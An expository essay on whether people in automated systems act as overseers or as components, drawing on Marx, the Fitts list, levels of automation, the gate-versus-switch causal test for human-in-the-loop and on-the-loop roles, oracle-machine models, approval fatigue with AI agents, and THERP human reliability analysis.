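# Humans as Overseers and Humans as Components of Automated Systems

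## Two views of the person in an automated system

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did or would otherwise do. It seldom removes people entirely. Pilots still sit in aircraft that hold their own course, and radiologists still read scans that software has already marked. Engineers, psychologists, economists and lawyers have described the people who remain in two ways. In one view, the person is an overseer who stands outside the process and is prepared and able to monitor it and to correct or stop it. In the other, the person is a component whose contribution is one of the working parts of the process.

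An operator works the night shift in the control room of a chemical plant. Automatic controllers hold the temperature and pressure in each vessel at values she has set. She watches the readings on screens, changes a setting when the raw material changes, and has a button that shuts the whole unit down. On this description she is in charge, because the plant runs on her instructions and she can stop it.

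An engineer who designed the plant might describe the same shift differently. The design includes a high-pressure alarm but no device that responds to it, so the operator must hear the alarm, find the right valve and open it within ten minutes. She connects the alarm to the valve, much as a relay would, and if she is too slow, the effect on the vessel is the same as if the valve had stuck.

An operator can accurately be described as both an overseer and a component of an automated system, but the two descriptions lead people to expect different things of her. People who see her as an overseer expect her to catch the machine's mistakes, and will probably hold her to account when she misses one. Those who see her as a component expect her to miss some, and place responsibility on the designer who made the plant depend on her.

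### Marx and the wartime psychologists

The two descriptions are older than the computer. Both appear in Karl Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858, published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. In *The Fragment on Machines*, the best-known part of the notebooks, Marx pictured the mechanised factory as a single automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, in which the workers are "cast merely as its conscious linkages".

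Marx starts with the hand tool, which carries the worker's activity to the material, so the result depends on the worker's skill. With machinery, the skill and strength are in the machine, and the worker passes the machine's action on to the raw material. The movement of the machinery therefore determines what the worker does, "and not the opposite". This comes about, he argued, because the division of labour breaks a craft into simpler and simpler operations, until they are mechanical enough for a mechanism to perform. Machinery makes the worker dependent, he wrote, only in so far as it serves as capital and the worker meets it as a wage-worker.

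In the same passage where Marx calls the worker a "linkage," he also gives the worker the job of supervising the machine and guarding against interruptions. But the machine determines the pace and content of that supervision.

Some pages later, Marx argued that the further growth of machinery, which had first made the worker a link in the production process, moves the worker out of that role. In his account, as large industry develops, output comes to depend less on hours of labour and more on science and technology, and the human being relates to production "more as watchman and regulator". The worker now "steps to the side of the production process instead of being its chief actor".

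Psychologists adopted the view of the person as a component for practical reasons during the Second World War. In 1939 Sir Frederick Bartlett's group at Cambridge began work on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured forces. According to a history from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the group's experiments were among the earliest in the field. Kenneth Craik, a member of the group, studied how a system's design affects the performance of the person who controls it by hand. After his death, the *British Journal of Psychology* published two of his papers on the theory of the human operator, subtitled "The operator as an engineering system" (1947) and "Man as an element in a control system" (1948).

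In the simplest control system, one part measures some quantity, another compares it with a target, and a third acts to reduce the difference. A gunner who keeps a sight on a moving aircraft does the comparing and some of the acting. An engineer who includes the gunner in a diagram of the system can ask how long his delay is and how large his error is, just as with an amplifier. The American psychologist Paul Fitts, who led the psychology branch of the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, built part of a report on equipment design around the same idea, "the concept of man as a link in a control system".

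### Task allocation and the Fitts list

If people and machines are both parts of a system, a designer has to decide which part does what. The name for this decision is task allocation, or function allocation. Its founding text is a report to the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of air traffic control. In it Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out four possible arrangements:

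- a fully automatic system with no human operators;
- an automatic system with a person as monitor and emergency controller;
- a semi-automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions;
- control by people, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them.

To help choose among them, they compared what people and machines do well. The comparison became known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the eleven original items, which are roughly as follows.

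| People appear to surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines appear to surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
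| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Judgment, the last item in the left-hand column, bears most directly on oversight. Fitts and colleagues explained it with the example of an experienced traffic controller who faces an emergency unlike any he has seen. He draws on similar cases, including some he has only heard about. No machine could do this in 1951, so they concluded that, to the degree that designers fail to reduce every operation to fixed procedures, "we need people around who can make judgments".

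The report also treats people as parts of the system. It says that a pilot keeping an aircraft steady "often acts as an error-reducing servo", a device that measures and corrects its own error. Researchers therefore measured the pilot's delay. In one flight experiment the report cites, experimenters disoriented blindfolded pilots and then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. Thomas Gordon, a psychologist who read a draft of the report, objected to relying on this model alone. He pointed out that a person's output is not always simply a function of the input, because much besides the incoming information affects it.

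Although the report valued human judgment, it proposed that machines monitor people rather than the reverse, because it considered people poor at long, inactive watching. For example, equipment would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with men moving the traffic and automatic devices providing most of the protection against collisions.

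Later engineers turned the list into a rule that assigns the machine every function it performs better and the person the rest. From the 1970s the rule had an acronym, MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou point out that the original was more cautious. Fitts and colleagues wrote that any list of human advantages needs a warning, since "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Under the rule, each new ability of machines moves an item from the left column to the right, and the person does whatever remains in the left column.

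The list has drawn heavy criticism. Some researchers object that it treats people and machines as rivals for the same functions, when the two work together and complement each other. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected it outright, arguing that neither people nor machines have fixed strengths and that giving a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which tasks tend to go to machines, namely those at which machines surpass people, but not as a set of instructions for designers.

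### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Craik's operator worked inside the control loop. By the later twentieth century, computers had taken over many such loops, and Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, described the remaining person's role as supervisory. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), he defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop by itself. The person sets the goals, watches, and intervenes when needed.

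If a person steers a distant robot directly, every correction has to cross the communication link, and a delay can make the motion unstable. If the robot instead receives a whole instruction, carries it out and reports back, it makes the fast corrections on site, and the delay slows only sending instructions and checking results. The operator in the chemical plant is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense for most of her shift, since she chooses the temperature and the controllers maintain it.

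Supervision comes in degrees, and Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for them. The version below paraphrases a table from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), as reprinted in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
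| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

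If the operator does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which no output takes effect without a person's contribution. Engineers call level 6 human-on-the-loop, meaning that the system acts by default and a person can intervene.

One number rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An air traffic display might gather and sort data without human help but leave every decision to the controller. The scale can also have more levels than people use in practice. Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management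 computer engaged for hours.

Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, quotes the remark in a 2020 paper hosted by the STS Roundtable. He also objects that a single scale can represent only cases where more automation means less human control, and he holds that there are others.

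### The argument

Put together, these ideas suggest that the amount of automation decides which description of the person is correct. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which runs:

1. When a machine takes over a person's tasks, the machine's needs define what is left for the person to do. The person therefore becomes a component.
2. Where AI cannot match complex human capacities, the person can judge what the AI does and correct it. There the person remains an overseer.
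3. So the view that applies to a person changes as automation advances.

Marx is the clearest source for the first premise, since he claims that the machinery determines the worker's activity. Using the Fitts list literally has a similar result, because it leaves the person with the tasks not given to the machine, which nobody chose for their own sake. In process control, what was left was often what Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described as responsibility for abnormal conditions. Parasuraman and colleagues support a weaker claim, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", but they do not say that this change makes the person a part of the machine.

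The second premise applies to AI what Fitts and colleagues wrote about judgment and machines in 1951. If the plant operator understands an unusual chemical reaction and the control software does not, she can see that the software's response is wrong and override it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) take a related position. They want AI to serve only as a support tool in high-risk work such as surgery, with people making the final decision. But they disagree with the first premise, writing that automation shifts people "from direct operators to supervisors", a higher position rather than the linkage that Marx described. They add that autonomous systems, which they distinguish from automation with fixed rules, can act faster than people react and in ways that people struggle to understand.

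The conclusion holds only if the boundary between human and machine abilities keeps moving, as Fitts and colleagues warned it might. It also applies task by task. On a single shift, the operator could be a component when she answers the pressure alarm and an overseer when she decides whether an unfamiliar batch is safe to run. The argument implies that as software becomes able to assess unfamiliar batches, her role as overseer shrinks and her role as component grows.

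The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a person cannot be both an overseer and a component, at least within a single task. The second is that losing tasks to a machine is enough to make a person a component. The third is that someone with an ability the machine lacks will also have the information, time and authority to use it.

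## How to tell an overseer from a component

The plant operator looked like a component when she answered the pressure alarm and like an overseer when she judged an unfamiliar batch. Those classifications relied on intuition, which people will not always share. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test based on cause and effect instead. Baum and Laux wrote the paper because researchers in computer science, law and psychology use the same words for different arrangements. "Human-in-the-loop", for instance, can describe an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

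### The causal test

To apply the test, take away the person's contribution and see whether the process still produces an output. If it cannot, she is in the loop, and Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. If the output would occur anyway but she could stop or change it, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. Their three definitions, in plain words, are:

- A human-in-the-loop is a person without whose contribution the process cannot produce an output that takes effect.
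- A human-on-the-loop is a person whom the process does not need in order to produce its output, but who can intervene to prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself.
- A human overseer is a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe only a person's place in the chain of causes. A bored, untrained guard with a working stop button is on the loop but is not an overseer, because an overseer must also be prepared, pay attention and make a real difference to the risk. Baum and Laux leave open how large that difference must be, since there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

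They also claim that oversight itself is always an on-the-loop role. An overseer supervises a system that is already running and need not take part in every decision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that adopts the test, reaches the same conclusion about routine approvals.

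The claim is harder to accept when applied to a pharmacist whose approval every prescription needs, and who reads each one and refuses those that are dangerous. Although she is a gate, most people would say she oversees the prescribing. Baum and Laux can account for her only by separating her two roles.

### Required approvals, vetoes and silent monitors

Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind, from gate to switch, between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale from Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 5 the machine needs the person's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, so this change looks like one more small step.

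A human gate blocks a system's output until someone acts, which is reassuring if the output is a missile launch but much less so if it is a call for help. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a gate delayed the response to the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in April 2019. The detection system reported a fire to a monitoring office without its exact location. Fire alarms in France do not call the fire brigade automatically, so the gate consisted of an employee on his third day in the job and the guard he had to send to look. The guard climbed to the attic of the building next door, and the brigade got its call more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

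Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, now constantly choose between gates and switches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers of permission. An agent may search and read without asking. It may send an email or modify a file while notifying the user, who can undo the action. It must wait for explicit approval before it deletes data or sends money.

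Even an approval screen does not show whether the user is a gate or a switch, because that depends on what the agent does if she doesn't answer in time. The guide says it can ask again, go ahead with a safe default, or abort. She is a gate if the agent keeps asking or aborts, but only a switch if it goes ahead, because an output then occurs without her. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes the degree of autonomy as a setting that can differ by task, tool and company policy. A colleague could therefore change an employee from a gate to a switch by editing a configuration file.

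A monitor who watches and rightly does nothing is a harder case. If the output needs her sign-off, she has a causal role in it, however routine her approval has become. If it does not, the output would have occurred without her. Baum and Laux say that she is still doing something, because she would have vetoed a faulty output. They think such watchful inaction makes up much of effective oversight. But a manager who looks only at outputs cannot tell a vigilant monitor from an absent one until the machine makes a mistake.

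When a monitor steps in, she becomes necessary for that one output, and she is hard to distinguish from a gate by looking at that output alone. Looking at the other outputs reveals the difference, because a gate is necessary for every output, while a monitor is necessary only for those she changes.

### Where the process begins and ends

The test applies to one process at a time, and a machine can contain several. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, routes itself around traffic, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes. She is a switch for the route, because she can override it but the car proceeds if she does not. She has no real-time role in emergency braking, which is over before she could correct it, but if she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, she influences the braking in advance. She is also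 a gate for the destination, because the car cannot set one without her.

Moving the boundary of a single process can also change whether a person counts as an overseer or a component. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, illustrate this with an automated production line and a human quality inspector. If the process is the machinery alone, the inspector oversees it from outside and removes defective products. If the process includes inspection, she is a human in the loop of a larger system. Manheim and Homewood say that management chooses between these descriptions when it documents how it supervises the system, and that the choice can affect how the system is run. A manager who counts the inspector as part of the line may notice that nobody checks the line as a whole, while a manager who places her outside it may assume that she does.

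The result of this test depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, as Baum and Laux accept, and they offer no rule for drawing them. A reasonable rule is to start from the output that matters. If the concern is defective goods reaching customers, the process ends at the loading bay and includes the inspector. If the concern is how many defects the machinery makes, the process ends with the machinery and the inspector is outside it. Once the output is fixed, the answer is no longer arbitrary. But a company that wants to report human oversight can choose the boundary that gives the answer it prefers, so a claim that someone oversees a system means little until the company specifies the process.

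### Intervening during operation, afterwards or in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by when a person on the loop can act. In the synchronous mode, she can watch the system as it runs and intervene at once, like a safety operator at a dashboard. In the asynchronous mode, she can review daily logs or weekly audits and correct the system's future behaviour, for example by changing its settings or having it retrained. In the anticipatory mode, she can set limits and permissions before the system operates.

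An intervention is live if it comes before the output takes effect, however many hours have passed. Baum and Laux therefore count a reviewer who checks a batch of decisions before their release as acting during operation, with a delay. This is hard to reconcile with their own test. The reviewer is a gate if the batch cannot go out until she signs it off, and a switch only if it goes out on schedule whether or not she has finished.

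Setting limits in advance raises a different problem, because every designer does it. Baum and Laux count it as human involvement in a running system if the system is already in service from its provider's point of view, the limits apply to a specific setting where someone uses it, and the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit is part of the design. A hospital that changes the alarm thresholds on a monitoring system it has bought would meet all three conditions.

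Only someone who acts during operation can change a decision as it is being made. But Baum and Laux suspect that reacting to AI agents' decisions may not be enough, because agents act quickly, in large numbers and in ways that are hard to inspect. Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable.

According to Manheim and Homewood, limits set in advance suffice without human oversight only if engineers have formalised all the relevant scenarios, as they do for simple devices such as fuel injector pumps. The experienced traffic controller whom Fitts and colleagues described in 1951 was valuable because he could handle an emergency unlike any he had seen. Nobody can write a specific limit for such an emergency beforehand. Advance limits are therefore likely to work best on well-understood tasks, where human judgment adds least.

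### Judgment formed independently of the machine

Two people can have the same causal role and think very differently, so Baum and Laux ask separately whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist who examines a mammogram flagged by software and considers the patient's history could have done so, and they call this arrangement complementary. They call it hybrid when a surgeon sees the boundaries of tissue through an augmented-reality overlay, because the overlay supplies part of what he perceives and he could not have reached the same judgment without it. They add that many cases fall in between.

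The answer does not depend on whether the person is a gate or a switch:

| | Could judge without the system | Judges through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A judge who passes sentence after seeing a risk score | A surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality overlay |
| Switch | A safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots | A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care |

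The clinician is the most troubling of the four cases. She can override the system's priorities and adjust its alarms. But after long use, the system's predictions have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger, and she relies on that sense even when she overrules the system. Baum and Laux consider her position precarious because an overseer's judgment must be at least partly independent of the system she oversees.

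Baum and Laux's wording, "could in principle", sets a low bar, because a judge who could form her own view may still just follow the score. They cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments systematically altered people's decisions, and sometimes made them worse, although those people formally had the final say.

Overseers have more trouble staying independent when systems are faster. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Laux said that nobody can meaningfully monitor and interrupt fast agents without relying on other AI tools to signal when something may be going wrong. He compared the result to a "hall of mirrors". The overseer has to trust the output of one AI system when judging another.

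### One person in both roles

A person can be both a gate and an overseer. The driver of the self-driving car has to set the destination, and she is also there to take over if the automatic driving fails. Baum and Laux call this role duality, and they insist that the two roles stay distinct even when one person holds both. As a gate, she is "a component of the machine's operational logic", and as an overseer she monitors the machine from outside.

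The driver is an easy case because her two roles concern different functions. The pharmacist is harder because she approves and oversees the same prescriptions. On a strict reading of the definitions, she cannot be a switch for a process that produces nothing without her. Dividing the process resolves this. If software drafts each prescription without her, she is outside that step and can reject the draft or report a fault in the software. She is a gate in the longer process that ends with the patient taking the medicine. She can therefore oversee the software's work, but she is badly placed to oversee the dispensing as a whole because her own approvals are part of it.

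The pharmacist is both an overseer and a component within a single task. She is therefore a counterexample to the premise, on which the argument that automation decides a person's role relied, that nobody can be both at once. It is still true that a person cannot stand outside a process she is part of, but this is a narrower claim.

Working as a gate keeps an overseer engaged and familiar with the system, which a distant monitor may not be. But an overseer who also has to keep the process moving has a reason not to stop it, and Baum and Laux also expect automation bias and a loss of critical distance. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show the person where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the conflict between the two roles.

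### Oversight separated from control

Manheim and Homewood instead define control as operational and technical measures, taken before or during operation, that prevent failures. They define oversight as detecting failures, repairing them and creating incentives to avoid the next one, either afterwards or at the level of management and policy. They draw partly on research about company boards, in which control is the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight is monitoring what others do without doing it oneself.

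Oversight can be active or passive. In active oversight, people monitor the system in real time and intervene or fix what goes wrong. Passive oversight includes alerts about unusual behaviour, appeals against automated decisions, liability for harm and reports of accidents. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment after discovering it, so passive oversight can be enough to correct the error. No one can reverse a fatal accident, although a report on it may prevent another.

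Baum and Laux condemn rubber-stamping, as do Manheim and Homewood, who write that some systems include a person only to check a box, which gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as a possible form of oversight, while Manheim and Homewood treat them as control. The two pairs also differ on a person who monitors a system live and can stop it with a button. Baum and Laux consider watching and stopping parts of one role. Manheim and Homewood say that she uses oversight to trigger control, because preventing a failure always requires some means of control as well as a way of noticing the failure.

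Their distinction is a little inconsistent, since they first place oversight after the event or in governance and then include real-time monitoring in it. They acknowledge that systems with adjustable autonomy make the distinction less clear. It is still useful to separate the ability to notice a problem from the ability to stop it, because a person can have one without the other. An auditor may understand exactly what a system did wrong and have no power over it. The plant operator can shut down her unit at any moment, but she will not know when to do so if she cannot interpret the readings.

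Manheim and Homewood say that every kind of oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. They give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex program. Automated tests can check the changes, but a person watching them in real time adds little, because even the program's developers often cannot tell what a change will affect.

### The loop as a computation

A person can be necessary to a process and still have almost no influence on its result. Chiodo and colleagues measure that influence with a model from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute.

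The model is an oracle machine, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with whatever answer comes back. The result depends on both the program, *T*, and the function that gives the oracle's answers, *f*. In a human-in-the-loop system, *T* is the software and *f* is the person. Chiodo and colleagues treat *f* as fixed only because the developer cannot choose the person's answers and has to design around them. They do not assume that the person is right, or even consistent.

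Chiodo and colleagues count only what they call real queries, because some questions make no difference to the result. A question is a real query if the program can take different paths depending on the answer and those paths do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person can also stop the program at any question, but stopping does not count as an output.

One example is a program that tries to guess a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers, *m* and *k*. The program first asks whether *m* is even. The answer rules out no value of *n*, so this is not a real query. It then asks whether *k* is even. The two answers together show whether *n* is even or odd, so the question about *k* is a real query, though it would not be one without the question about *m*. The number of times a system consults someone is a poor measure of how much she influences it.

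Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of arrangement by their real queries:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can let the program finish or stop it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, which means that each input has a fixed output whoever the person is.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into a single question.
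- In involved interaction there are several, with no limit set in advance, and the program computes further after each answer. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A route planner can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also let her say that she wants to visit her sibling, then ask when she needs to arrive, what she has to bring and who is coming with her, basing each question on her earlier answers. It might then suggest taking the train or going another day.

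A program can solve more problems if it can keep computing after it receives an oracle's answer. Suppose an oracle reports whether a given program runs forever. The program can then solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, by asking the oracle once and reversing the answer. If it must output the oracle's answer unchanged, no rewording of the question will solve the problem.

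The model does not capture how hard the work is for a person. Answering a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions gives the same information as making one choice among 2²⁰ (more than a million) options. A person can answer the 20 questions in a few minutes but could never read all the options, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge.

Necessity and influence can now be compared directly:

| Arrangement | Is the person a gate or a switch? | How much can her answer shape the result? |
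|---|---|---|
| She must accept or reject a single result | Gate | Trivial monitoring |
| A single result takes effect unless she vetoes it | Switch | Trivial monitoring |
| She must choose one of several results | Gate | Endpoint action |
| The program cannot finish without her answers to a series of questions | Gate | Involved interaction |

The required yes-or-no approval is the clearest example of how the two tests measure different things. No result takes effect without the person's approval, but she can add nothing to the result. "Trivial" is a misleading word for her position, however, because the model excludes refusals from its count, and refusing is often the main reason to have an overseer. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to stop a machine a crucial safety role.

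### When a real choice becomes a formality

An arrangement can also change category without any change in the software. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the credit scorer SCHUFA, which sent banks a score for each loan applicant. Formally, the bank made the final decision, which would be endpoint action. But a bank that accepts everyone above a certain score and rejects everyone below it makes the whole arrangement a total function. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

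The example exposes a gap in the model. An engineer can tell whether a question is a real query by studying the design, because that depends on what the program would do with each possible answer. But whether the bank has slipped back into trivial monitoring depends on the answers it actually gives, so a regulator who has only the design documents cannot tell.

People who approve a software agent's actions can also slip from overseer to component. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a certain type of action, developers should consider approving it automatically. That is sensible if the users were judging each request. If they were clicking by reflex, developers would count the clicks as evidence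 that the action is safe and remove the approval step, when in fact nobody had been reviewing the requests.

### Responsibility against explainability

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, partly because it makes a system easier to understand. Each real query to a person has to describe some of what the software is doing in terms she can follow, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones with readable questions between them. If a credit system prompts a lender to judge whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, the lender learns that the postcode might affect the score and can object.

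When a person and the software exchange questions and answers, responsibility becomes harder to trace, because each answer changes what the software does next and each question changes how the person sees the case. If the result harms someone, even a complete log may not show which contribution caused it. In trivial monitoring or endpoint action, by contrast, the person decides whether to use the system and what to do with its output, so her contribution is easy to identify, although nobody may be able to explain how the machine reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between legal responsibility and technical explainability unavoidable.

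Chiodo and colleagues base this claim on the structure of the arrangements and do not measure it in real cases. It seems right as a tendency, but "unavoidable" is probably too strong. For example, a record of 20 questions and answers might make a failure easier to trace if one of the answers was plainly wrong. Chiodo and colleagues also note that a person who is easy to identify is not necessarily at fault, and they warn against scapegoating the person in any of the three arrangements.

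### Three meanings of "component"

Writers who describe a person as a component may mean that she is causally necessary, that someone treats her as a part in a calculation, or that she functions without independent judgment. Each of these can be true without the others.

A causally necessary person is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, as the guard at Notre-Dame was. A judge is also a gate, because no sentence takes effect until she passes it, but that does not make her work mechanical.

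An analyst treats a person as a part in a calculation by giving her a number. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers see 90% of a system's outputs, notice 80% of the errors in them and correct 75% of the errors they notice, they correct 54% of all the system's errors, assuming the errors are spread evenly. An analyst can do this calculation for an overseer as easily as for a gate, and it doesn't change how the overseer works.

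A person functions without independent judgment when her response follows from the machine's output, so that a rule could replace her. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux described hiring software whose developer set a fairness threshold requiring the group with the lower selection rate to reach at least 80% of the other group's rate. The software then picks four of ten men and three of ten women, which gives 75%. A reviewer who rejects the shortlist only because 75 is less than 80 does what a line of code could do. A reviewer who considers whether selecting three women and four men is unfair in so small a group uses her own judgment, whatever she decides. A person can lack independent judgment without being necessary, for example when she can veto decisions but never reviews them.

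The claim that automation turns people into components therefore needs a separate test for each meaning of "component". In the causal meaning, the claim is often backwards, because a machine that no longer needs a person's approval can produce its output without them. Marx's later work describes a similar situation, in which the worker steps to the side of the production process. Whether she still exercises judgment there depends on how people behave once a machine does most of the work.

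## How safety engineers calculate with a person as a component

When the high-pressure alarm sounds, the plant operator has ten minutes to find and open the right valve. An engineer who has to show that the plant is safe needs to know how often the operator will fail. The engineer can get failure rates for the alarm and the valve from tests and maintenance records, and can use human reliability analysis for the operator. This is a group of methods for estimating the probability that a person performs a task to the required standard.

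The best-known of these methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and a colleague named Rook developed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where it was first applied to nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out the method for reactors and estimates how often people make mistakes in common tasks, such as reading a meter or restoring a valve after maintenance. Researchers for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collected 1,976 records of human reliability data from just 19 risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants.

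Swain and Guttmann assume that "the human can be treated analytically, much as are other components". They add that people do not function like other components, because human performance varies far more. Their calculation treats the operator as a component but does not claim that she lacks judgment.

### Splitting a task into steps

An analyst using THERP first defines the failure of concern, such as a safety pump that does not start. The analyst then lists the human actions that could contribute to it, estimates the probability of error for each action, and works out how those errors would affect the system. If the result is unacceptable, the analyst recommends changes and calculates again.

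Engineers turn the list of actions into a tree. At each action the tree splits into two branches, one for getting it right and one for getting it wrong, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. Each probability has to reflect what happened earlier on the path, because someone who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make another.

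Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates two gauges, one after the other, with a 5% chance of getting either one wrong. How often he gets both wrong depends on how closely the two mistakes are linked:

| Link between the two mistakes | Chance of getting the second gauge wrong after getting the first wrong | Chance of getting both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% |
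| Intermediate | 20% | 1% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% |

Suppose the plant stays safe as long as at least one of the two gauges is right. An analyst who wrongly treats the mistakes as unrelated underestimates the danger by a factor of four in the intermediate case. The factor is 20 if the mistakes are completely linked, for example because the technician set up his test equipment badly and used it on both gauges. Swain and Guttmann warn that treating linked mistakes as unrelated can lead analysts to significantly underestimate how much people contribute to failures.

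The tree can also include people who correct mistakes. If a colleague checks the technician's work and catches an error, the error doesn't affect the plant. But the two people, like the two gauges, are not independent. Swain and Guttmann say that inexperienced analysts most often go wrong by ignoring the relationships among operators and supervisors, and between operators and their equipment.

### Adjusting for stress and working conditions

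The first estimate for each step assumes average conditions. The analyst then adjusts it for what Swain and Guttmann call performance shaping factors. These include external factors, such as lighting, noise, staffing and the quality of written instructions, and internal ones, such as training and motivation. Swain and Guttmann treat stress as a separate class and say it can arise when a job's demands do not match the worker's abilities.

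In an illustration from Swain and Guttmann, a task has an error probability of 0.001, with an uncertainty range from 0.0001 to 0.01. The analyst might halve the estimate to 0.0005 if conditions are particularly good, or double it to 0.002 if they are particularly bad, but the range stays the same. They say that halving or doubling is only an example, and that nobody could write an equation for the combined effect of all the factors, because the factors interact in complex ways.

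Stress in a rare emergency is especially hard to estimate. Analysts for the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study assumed that a complete break in one of a reactor's largest pipes would put operators under extreme stress. They had no operators to study because no such break had ever happened.

Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that their figures are weak. Most are extrapolated from loosely related tasks or based on their own best judgment, and they call this "a regrettable state of affairs". They report that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish authority in the field, compared such a handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, who can do quite a lot with it but sometimes needs a surgeon.

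### The operator in a fault tree

THERP trees run forward in time from a person's first action to the result, while a fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through everything that could have caused it. An engineer drawing one for the chemical plant puts the ruptured vessel at the top. The vessel ruptures only if the pressure rises dangerously and nobody relieves it. Nobody relieves it if the alarm fails, the operator does not respond correctly in time, or the valve sticks.

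In an example with invented figures, the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, the alarm fails 1% of the time, the operator 10% and the valve 1%. An engineer would get the operator's 10% from a THERP tree of her steps, such as noticing the alarm and choosing the right valve. If the three failures are independent, the pressure goes unrelieved in about 12% of cases, and the vessel ruptures about once in 85 years.

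An alarm and a valve that never failed would raise the interval only to 100 years, while clearer labels that halved the operator's failure rate would raise it to about 145 years. The calculation therefore gives the company a reason to improve the operator's working conditions, which it might otherwise have neglected.

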